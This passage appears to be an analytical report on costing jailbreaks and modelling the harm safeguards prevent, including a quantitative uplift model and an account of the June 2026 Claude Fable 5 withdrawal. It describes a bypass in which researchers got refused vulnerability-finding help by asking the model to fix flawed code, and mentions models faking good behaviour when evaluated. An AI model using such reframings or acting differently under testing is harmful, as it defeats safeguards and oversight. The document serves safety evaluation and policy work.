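A well-funded group may have better tools than the testers, in which case the published prices overstate what an attack would cost that group. It helps to report the time, expertise and equipment an attack takes separately, as smart card evaluators do when they rate attacks. A regulator could then see that an attack cost 58 dollars for someone who already had a year's experience and a private toolkit.

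### Attackers who adapt and automate

FAR.AI's test left out all adaptive attacks, which change according to how the model responds. Its head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Yet one would expect adaptive attacks to work best against a well-defended model. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that they account for most of the attacks that still succeed against these two models, while fixed disguises hardly work any more.

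The results for GPT-5.5 show how much the omission can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it among 1,500 candidates, whereas AISI's experts broke its cyber safeguards. If the six hours in The Star's account refer to this model, and if an expert costs 200 dollars an hour, the attack cost 1,200 dollars. That is less than a tenth of the 14,200 dollars that FAR.AI reports as a lower bound for clean results on other models. The tests were about two months apart and OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, so the results do not contradict each other. Still, a lower bound for fixed attacks does not establish one for attacks in general.

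FAR.AI's reason for the omission is that an adaptive attack costs more, because it needs a long search against the live model. Defenders can make the same point as their first reply. The search also leaves a record of refused requests, and a developer can become stricter with the account that sent them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged a user as high-risk. This reply is weaker against an attacker who can open new accounts cheaply than against one with a single account.

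Labour used to be the largest part of the cost of breaking a safeguard, but automation is removing it. When a program searches for attacks, as in AISI's automated method, the attacker pays for computing and waits, so a claim such as "seven hours of expert time" no longer describes what an attack requires. The price of that computing may fall while the safeguards stay the same. Costs measured before such tools existed need to be measured again.

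Defenders have the same tools and can use them first. OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 and improve its defences against them. It ran new rounds on GPT-6 Astra with its latest automated attackers. The developer also knows its own system and can attack it before launch without having its accounts closed. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer's automated attackers are at least as good as those outside. A safety case can include a record of who found each jailbreak first as evidence that they are.

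### The cheapest model on the market

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If several models could help with the same task, the cost of getting help from any of them is the lowest of their separate costs:

$$C_{\text{market}} = \min_i C_i.$$

In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in all four domains where FAR.AI found a working attack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on their own safeguards did not change the cost of breaking Grok. A developer therefore cannot multiply its own high attack cost by the number of would-be attackers and present the result as harm prevented, because some of them will have used a cheaper model to attack instead.

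The developer can reply that its safety case is about its own model. If the safeguards hold, the model adds little to what attackers can already do, even if that is a lot. This reply is sound, but it leaves the public no safer from the other models. FAR.AI would address those models through its Minimal Standard, which governments could require their suppliers to meet.

Developers can also argue that the models are not interchangeable. The minimum counts only models that are good enough for the task, and the most capable ones may be among the best defended. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI calls the delay that strong safeguards can buy an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely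 available. On this view, a high attack cost on the best model is worth having even though it will not last. But the developer then has to state how many months it expects the cost to matter, and in the cyber domain that period has been shrinking.

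## Turning attack cost into an estimate of harm

A regulator who knows that a safeguard takes seven hours to break still cannot tell how much harm it prevents. Seven hours may deter someone acting on a whim but hardly matters to someone who has set aside a year. To estimate harm from the time an attack takes, a developer needs to model how many attackers there are, how long they keep trying, and how much the chatbot improves their chances. Clymer and colleagues do this for their weapons chatbot, in the fullest published argument of this kind. Their developer is imaginary and their numbers are illustrative, but they believe real developers could follow the method.

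### What the top claim rests on

Three claims support the top claim, that the safeguarded chatbot adds no more than $T$ to expected harm:

1. The chatbot can add that much harm only by helping novices along one specific pathway.
2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own policies, the harm added along that pathway stays below $T$.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the chatbot is available.

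Most of the paper is about claim 2. The developer must show that its tests give an upper bound on the risk for the next month, and that it will correct the problem within a month of seeing the risk climb towards $T$. Correcting it may mean patching the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the chatbot. A developer that tests thoroughly but has no plan for restricting its product would have an incomplete case. The AI Security Institute, where several of the paper's authors work, summarises the paper in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which describes the continued testing as a continuous signal of risk.

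The tests can limit the risk only if they resemble real use. Among other things, the model must behave the same way in tests as it does with the public. Clymer and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would need fresh evidence of this for each new model. Experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) listed models' awareness of being evaluated among their concerns about current tests.

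### From red-team hours to evasion curves

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the pathway. Each member of the red team then tries to get the safeguarded chatbot to answer them, and the developer draws that tester's safeguard evasion curve from the hours spent and the requests answered. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The curve stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply if the tester finds a universal jailbreak, but climbs steadily if every request needs its own trick.

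The rules favour the testers, so that the curves understate what a novice would have to spend. Testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas someone building a weapon needs particular answers at particular times. Testers may also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. Contractors earn a bonus for success, hold no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they do much worse than the others. The people who build the safeguards do not see the requests, so they cannot tune the safeguards to the test.

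In normal service, the developer patches the chatbot and its classifiers every 24 hours by retraining them on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any patch arrived. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three answered requests, because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day.

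The developer also tests bans separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their hours instead. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which sets the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

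Suppose a tester needs 40 hours to get 30 answers and triggers six bans, and each new account takes 20 hours to obtain. Replacing the banned accounts adds 120 hours, so the curve reaches 30 answers at 160 hours. Bans account for three quarters of that time, and an attacker who could get accounts easily would avoid that part.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them to attacks longer than any the testers tried. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation difficult, which is one reason they want testing to continue for as long as the chatbot is available.

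### The uplift model

The uplift model turns the curves into an estimate of yearly harm. Experts on the threat supply most of the inputs:

- $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm along the pathway.
- $D$ is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- $f(t)$ describes how much time $t$ novices are willing to spend, as a probability density.
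- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ are the chances of success after time $t$, without the chatbot and with an unprotected version of it.
- $Q$ is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected chatbot.
- $E(r)$ is the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests. This comes from the evasion curves.

The expected harm per year without the chatbot, and with the safeguarded chatbot, is

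$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt, \qquad R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

and the uplift is the difference, $U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$. (The paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the formula for $R_{\text{none}}$, but its own definitions call for $p_{\text{none}}$.) The chance of success with safeguards, $p_{\text{post}}$, follows from

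$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In this model, safeguards only slow attackers down. A novice who would spend time $r/Q$ on a project with the unprotected chatbot needs an extra $E(r)$ with the safeguarded one, and then has the same chance of success.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Novices make 100 attempts a year. Half of the novices give up after 3 months and the other half after 9. Getting past the safeguards takes 4 months.

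| | Chance of success, 3-month attempts | Chance of success, 9-month attempts | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.30 | none |
| Unprotected chatbot | 0.5% | 3% | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| Safeguarded chatbot | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The 9-month novices have 5 months left after breaking the safeguards, and 5 months with the unprotected chatbot would give them a 1.2% chance of success. The 3-month novices run out of time before they get any help from the chatbot. The formula does not cover them, so the example assumes that they work without the chatbot and keep their 0.1% chance. If each success did a billion dollars of damage, the safeguards would cut the uplift from 1.45 billion dollars a year to 350 million, and the developer would compare the lower figure with $T$.

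All of the remaining uplift comes from the patient half of the attackers, because safeguards that work by slowing attackers down are least effective against the most patient ones.

Four months is also far longer than any attack time measured in the tests described so far. If a novice took ten times as long as the 7 or so hours that AISI's expert needed, that would still be less than two weeks of full-time work. If we interpolate linearly between the success rates in the example, the uplift would then be about 1.3, which is hardly better than having no safeguards. To delay an attacker by months, safeguards have to set the attacker back repeatedly, through bans and patches.

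Now suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy. $E(r)$ drops to almost nothing, $p_{\text{post}}$ becomes the same as $p_{\text{pre}}$, and the uplift goes back to 1.45 because the protection is gone for all 100 attempts.

### How long the developer has to react

The extra harm arrives some time after publication, because attackers still need months to finish their projects. Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to estimate how much time this delay gives the developer. Novices start their projects on random dates, and the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. Novices who are partway through keep their progress. The simulation calculates how long that progress would have taken with the unprotected chatbot, then has them continue from that point at the faster rate.

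In the invented example, a novice who spends 9 months on an attempt may have already spent 2 of them failing to break the safeguards when the jailbreak is published. The novice then gets 7 months of unhindered help, which raises the chance of success from 1.2% to about 2.1%. Someone who has already spent the full 4 months on evasion gains nothing from the publication. The first people to get all 9 months of unhindered help are those who start when the jailbreak is published, and they finish 9 months after that.

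With the settings that Clymer and colleagues chose, the risk exceeds $T$ three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to act within one month, so it has enough time to restrict access even if the safeguards fail completely.

Those three months depend on the settings, including how far below the threshold the risk started. In the invented example, the uplift passes $T$ after about 7 months if $T$ is one extra success a year, but in less than two and a half months if $T is half that, because the quick attackers benefit first. A developer who only just meets the threshold has the least time to react when something goes wrong.

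The three months start when the jailbreak emerges, but the developer's month starts only when the developer notices the danger. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the developer notices, a month is no longer enough. The argument therefore also needs a claim about how quickly the developer detects misuse.

The simulation assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start, which is implausible for a jailbreak that makes the news. If the number of attempts in the example doubled, expected successes would eventually reach 3.5 a year and the uplift 3.2, more than twice the original figure for the unprotected chatbot. However, the published pseudo-code seems to mistakenly count the progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would make the simulated risk too high.

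### Where caution helps and where it does not

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false. They say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that the model errs by overestimating risk, and this is true of several of them.

The formulas assume that the chatbot affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, but it could also encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. The formulas use the same $a$ with and without the chatbot, and choosing a higher $a$ does not fully correct for this. Suppose the safeguarded chatbot in the example draws in 50 extra novices, with the same mix of patience. The true uplift is then $150 \times 0.65\% - 0.30$, or about 0.68. Setting $a$ to 150 in both formulas gives only 0.53, because it also counts the extra novices in the case without the chatbot, where they would never have tried. The developer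 needs a separate value of $a$ for each case, and of $D$ too if the chatbot leads people to more destructive plans. The model also ignores novices who give up for fear of arrest, but that omission is conservative.

Attempts are not independent either, since attackers can share a jailbreak. The expected number of successes is still the sum of the individual chances, but those chances have to include the possibility of sharing. If there is a 10% chance that a jailbreak is public throughout a given year, the expected successes in the example rise from 0.65 to 0.76. This average does not show that successes would cluster in the years when a jailbreak is public. Each success might do more damage in those years because responders would already be busy.

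The model also assumes that novices make the same requests they would make to an unprotected chatbot, at a fixed daily rate, and gain nothing from extra answers. The daily limit is plausible for troubleshooting, where the next question depends on how the last experiment went, but less so for instructions that someone can copy down in one sitting. Attackers might also take their easier questions to another model and use the jailbreak only for the rest. A developer can allow for these possibilities by assuming a high daily limit and a small number of essential requests, though this makes it harder for the safeguards to pass.

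The argument assumes that harm takes many requests over at least two weeks, and cautious estimates cannot compensate if that assumption is false. If a few answers are enough, the attacker needs to get through only a few times, and a response time of one month is too slow to help. The developer can put these facts into the model, but then the safety case fails. Clymer and colleagues find the argument difficult to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. The argument therefore probably does not cover some cyber misuse, where an attacker might get a working exploit in a single session.

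Cautious assumptions also cannot account for a pathway that nobody has thought of. The claim that only one pathway matters depends on experts not having missed another important one.

Experts also supply most of the numbers. Clymer and colleagues list expert assessment as the only evidence that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs are conservative, and that the simulation's assumptions are. The conservative choice is not always obvious. A higher $p_{\text{none}}$, the chance that a novice succeeds without the chatbot, makes the chatbot look safer, so the cautious choice is a low value. If unaided novices in the example succeeded twice as often, the uplift would fall from 0.35 to 0.10. Being cautious about several inputs can also greatly inflate the estimate, because the model multiplies them together. Doubling each of four such inputs makes the result 16 times as high. Clymer and colleagues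 also warn that evaluations which are too conservative may raise false alarms.

Researchers have tested expert judgement on at least one closely related question, by asking forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial. The trial, run by the company Active Site, measured whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. A safety case that consults only specialists may therefore be missing the better forecasters. The forecasts of biological risk also moved much closer together once the forecasters had seen the trial results and each other's answers. This suggests that experiments of this kind can settle some of the disagreement,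 although forecasts that agree can still be wrong.

### Models from other groups

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI and its partners, models attacks in much more detail but leaves out safeguards. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each step of the attack. Experts estimated how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

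The AI models of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The decreases may reflect the method more than the effect of AI. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the team used a language model to simulate five experts. In the two scenarios where losses fell, this simulated panel often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. Where both kinds of estimate exist, the humans sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated panel did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

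They assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's capabilities, and suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. A single probability is simpler than an evasion curve but loses information. In the worked example, a factor of 0.24 would reproduce the total uplift of 0.35, but it would assign about 0.05 of that uplift to the 3-month novices, who get no help. A developer using such a factor could not tell which attackers its safeguards stop.

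In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) include a factor for how a developer releases its model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for published weights. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year. For a model that can sometimes break into a simulated company network from start to finish, they calculate that the factor would have to fall to about 1.5% to keep the extra harm below a billion dollars a year. Restrictions would therefore have to prevent more than 98% of the harm that public access would cause, whereas the safeguards in the invented example prevent 76%.

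That 1.5% is a rough target at best. The estimate of 500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to a trillion, and if the extra harm grows in proportion, the target could be anywhere from 0.75% to 7.5%. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves for illustration, and say that their evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions work, which is the number a safety case for safeguards has to establish.

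For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find the evidence too limited to set a numerical threshold. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nonetheless estimates the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. His model has six inputs, including how many people could make a virus, how many of those would try, and how often a release would take off. Without AI help, he puts the chance at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimates that it would rise to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%, if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helped with planning the attack, and nobody took countermeasures.

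Six experts and five superforecasters gave similar estimates when they reviewed Righetti's report, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Because they had seen his analysis, their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. Righetti modelled a different event, so the risk levels are not comparable, but in both his report and the survey, AI is predicted to multiply the risk by between five and seven.

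### The charge of false precision

Critics object that numbers like these look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts where participants doubted whether more detailed models are worth having when data are so poor, because the detail can create "a false sense of accuracy".

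Jackson and colleagues also criticize most current models for treating their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and if several estimates are wrong in the same direction, the final range is too narrow. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by taking all the values in each simulated draw from the same expert, so that an optimist's numbers stay together. The lack of outcomes to check the models against is harder to fix. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

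Many of the models may also give only lower bounds on risk, since they leave out any scenario that nobody chose to include. This is a serious problem for a safety case, whose top claim is that the risk is below $T$. Jackson and colleagues point out that a lower bound can be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first, but setting or enforcing a threshold may require an upper bound.

The usual defence is that deciding to release a model already implies some estimate of the risk, and that a written number at least shows people where they disagree. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but generally prefer an uncertain model to none. This defence is reasonable as long as the developer also reports how the estimate changes with the inputs. In the worked example, if the number of attempts could range from about 33 to 300 instead of being exactly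 100, the uplift could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.05 successes a year. The same safeguards might then pass or fail a threshold of 0.5 successes a year.

The share of the uplift that remains after safeguards, 0.35 out of 1.45 or 24%, is the same whatever the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both cancel out. It depends on the success curves, how long attackers persist, and the time that safeguards add, which red teams can measure at least in part. A developer can therefore defend "our safeguards remove about three quarters of the added risk" more easily than "the added risk is below $T$". But removing three quarters may not be enough if the unprotected model is dangerous, and deciding whether it is enough requires an estimate of the total added risk.

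## Judging how much a successful attack unlocks

A developer can also argue that a successful attack does little harm because the attacker could get most of the same help elsewhere. This argument compares the help obtained through a single jailbreak with the tools an attacker already has. The uplift model in the weapons example instead compares having the chatbot with having no chatbot, across a population of attackers over a year.

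Suppose a jailbreak opens a set of tasks $J$. For each task $x$, let $m(x)$ measure how well an attacker does with the jailbroken model, and $b(x)$ how well they do with the best other tool within their reach. The most that the jailbreak adds on any task is

$$g = \max_{x \in J}\,\max\bigl(0,\; m(x) - b(x)\bigr).$$

The developer can try to keep dangerous tasks out of $J$, or show that $b(x)$ is already about as high as $m(x)$. Anthropic argued both in June 2026, when the US government forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

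### The safety margin

To keep dangerous tasks out of $J$, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Imagine a classifier that gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything from $\tau$ upwards, while requests that could do real harm start at a higher score $h$. A jailbreak disguises a request and so lowers its score by some amount $\delta$. Requests whose undisguised score is below $\tau + \delta$ now get through, and none of them is harmful as long as

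$$\delta \le h - \tau.$$

With $h = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.3$, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 0.3 unlocks only requests that score between 0.3 and 0.6, all of them harmless. If the developer had set $\tau$ at 0.6 to annoy fewer users, the same disguise would let through everything that scores below 0.9, including much of the harmful range.

The width of the margin plays a similar role to the certified radius for image classifiers, but nobody has proved a limit on $\delta$ for text. A good disguise can make a very dangerous request look innocent, and a classifier may give some dangerous requests a low score even when they aren't disguised.

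Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of harmful help, and a universal jailbreak obtains a whole class of it. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It usually rates the narrow ones as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only a limited amount with them.

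For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
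| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

These risk classes already depend on what other companies' models can do, since a search for a software flaw is high-risk if only Fable 5 can find the flaw and low-risk if many models can. This distinction is hard to enforce because the classifier has to decide before anyone has found the flaw, and a request to check code looks the same whether the flaw is obvious or hard to find.

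At launch, when a classifier blocked a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A blocked attacker still got whatever help Opus 4.8 would give, so jailbreaking Fable 5 gained them at most the extra help it could give beyond that.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

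Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave to selected organisations without the cyber safeguards. Before the launch, an outside tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques.

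Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards with a much simpler method. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the account of Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to fix the code, it wrote patches. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Since a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

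Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he spoke to the Treasury Secretary the same day. On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, and when the company did not, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing export controls.

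The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, this included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

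### The government's case and Anthropic's

Officials judged how serious the jailbreak was by the capabilities of the model behind the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described it as a bypass of the guardrails that separate the public product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious, and added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

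The government also objected to how Anthropic responded. Sacks said officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he declined. In a remark to Politico quoted by IAPP, a privacy association, a senior White House official called export controls a "last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Someone close to Anthropic disputed this account, telling Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials may also have had other motives. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

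Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the answers it produced. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says these identified a small number of minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers if regulators applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

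After more testing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Exploit writing is in the high-risk class that the classifiers should block, so some of what the Amazon researchers obtained fell outside the harmless category. The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's claim better than the safety margin does.

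Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals made the same comparison. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter and Anthropic's tests cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Because the researchers used code with known flaws, their demonstration could not show whether the technique would also make Fable 5 find flaws that only Mythos can find. Testing this would require trying the technique on code with such flaws and comparing the results with those of weaker models, and Anthropic does not describe doing so.

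The government had even less public evidence for its stronger claim. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Nothing Anthropic or Moussouris described goes nearly that far. Still, officials had to decide within a day, and a jailbreak demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can do. Caution was reasonable until someone had tested the technique's limits, but it did not require shutting out every foreign user indefinitely.

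A finding by AISI may deserve more concern than Amazon's. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's model card, which reports that AISI built a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out with tools. If a safety case claims that attacks unlock little, a jailbreak that works over long tasks, even one that is not yet universal, challenges that claim more than one that produces patches.

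### A demand nobody could meet

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials in the talks demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Sacks had publicly asked only for a patch for one jailbreak. Many security experts replied that nobody knows how to build safeguards that can't be bypassed. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by the hackers' group AI Village, opposed the controls but agreed with the Commerce Secretary that determined attackers can break guardrails.

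Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also points to a proof published that same month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. It shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, but not how much a successful prompt unlocks. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the controls.

Moussouris argued that even the one reported bypass could not meaningfully be fixed, because defenders need a model that fixes flaws and explains them. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong.

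The patch probably did little to reduce harm. Anthropic sends the newly blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests, so an attacker loses little. Programmers with harmless requests, however, get a weaker model more often. The patch did give the government a fix it could cite. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

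### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or for a large speed-up of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
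- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, gets 0.

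The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

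Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly the logarithm of some quantity, such as the number of tasks opened or of people who could use the technique, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But if the capability gain is zero, the product should be zero however many people have the jailbreak, and a sum would not reflect this. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. The Amazon technique, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market, would probably get the lowest level on the scale if Anthropic's tests of it are right.

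The sum can also produce odd rankings. Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that anyone could use and that gives expert-level help on every task scores 12 while its finder keeps it secret. A public jailbreak that is just as broad and easy to use but gives only slight help scores 13. That may be the right order for deciding what to patch immediately, but the secret jailbreak would score 16 if it leaked.

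The assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it, which prevents a developer from playing down a result after the calculation. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, and a weakness that will take a long time to patch. A developer can still score itself too leniently on the axes, especially on capability gain, where a zero ends the scoring.

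### When the baseline moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool can. These jailbreaks get a higher level than one in which a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so in that case the capability gain and the level are both zero.

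Comparing what attackers can do with a model to what they could do without it is the right way to decide whether withdrawing that model would protect anyone. It works less well for judging a whole industry. Suppose attackers have tools that score 50 on some scale of ability. Two developers each release a model that scores 60, and somebody jailbreaks both. Each developer can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers who lost its model would still have the other one. Yet attackers have gone from 50 to 60, and would fall back to 50 only if both models disappeared.

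A developer's claim that a jailbreak unlocks little is stronger if other models give the same help without being jailbroken, as Anthropic said they did in the Amazon case. If the baseline also includes jailbroken models, a developer can use a rival's weak safeguards to excuse its own. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Including that jailbreak in the baseline would lower the score of the next Fable 5 jailbreak until OpenAI patched GPT-5.6 Sol.

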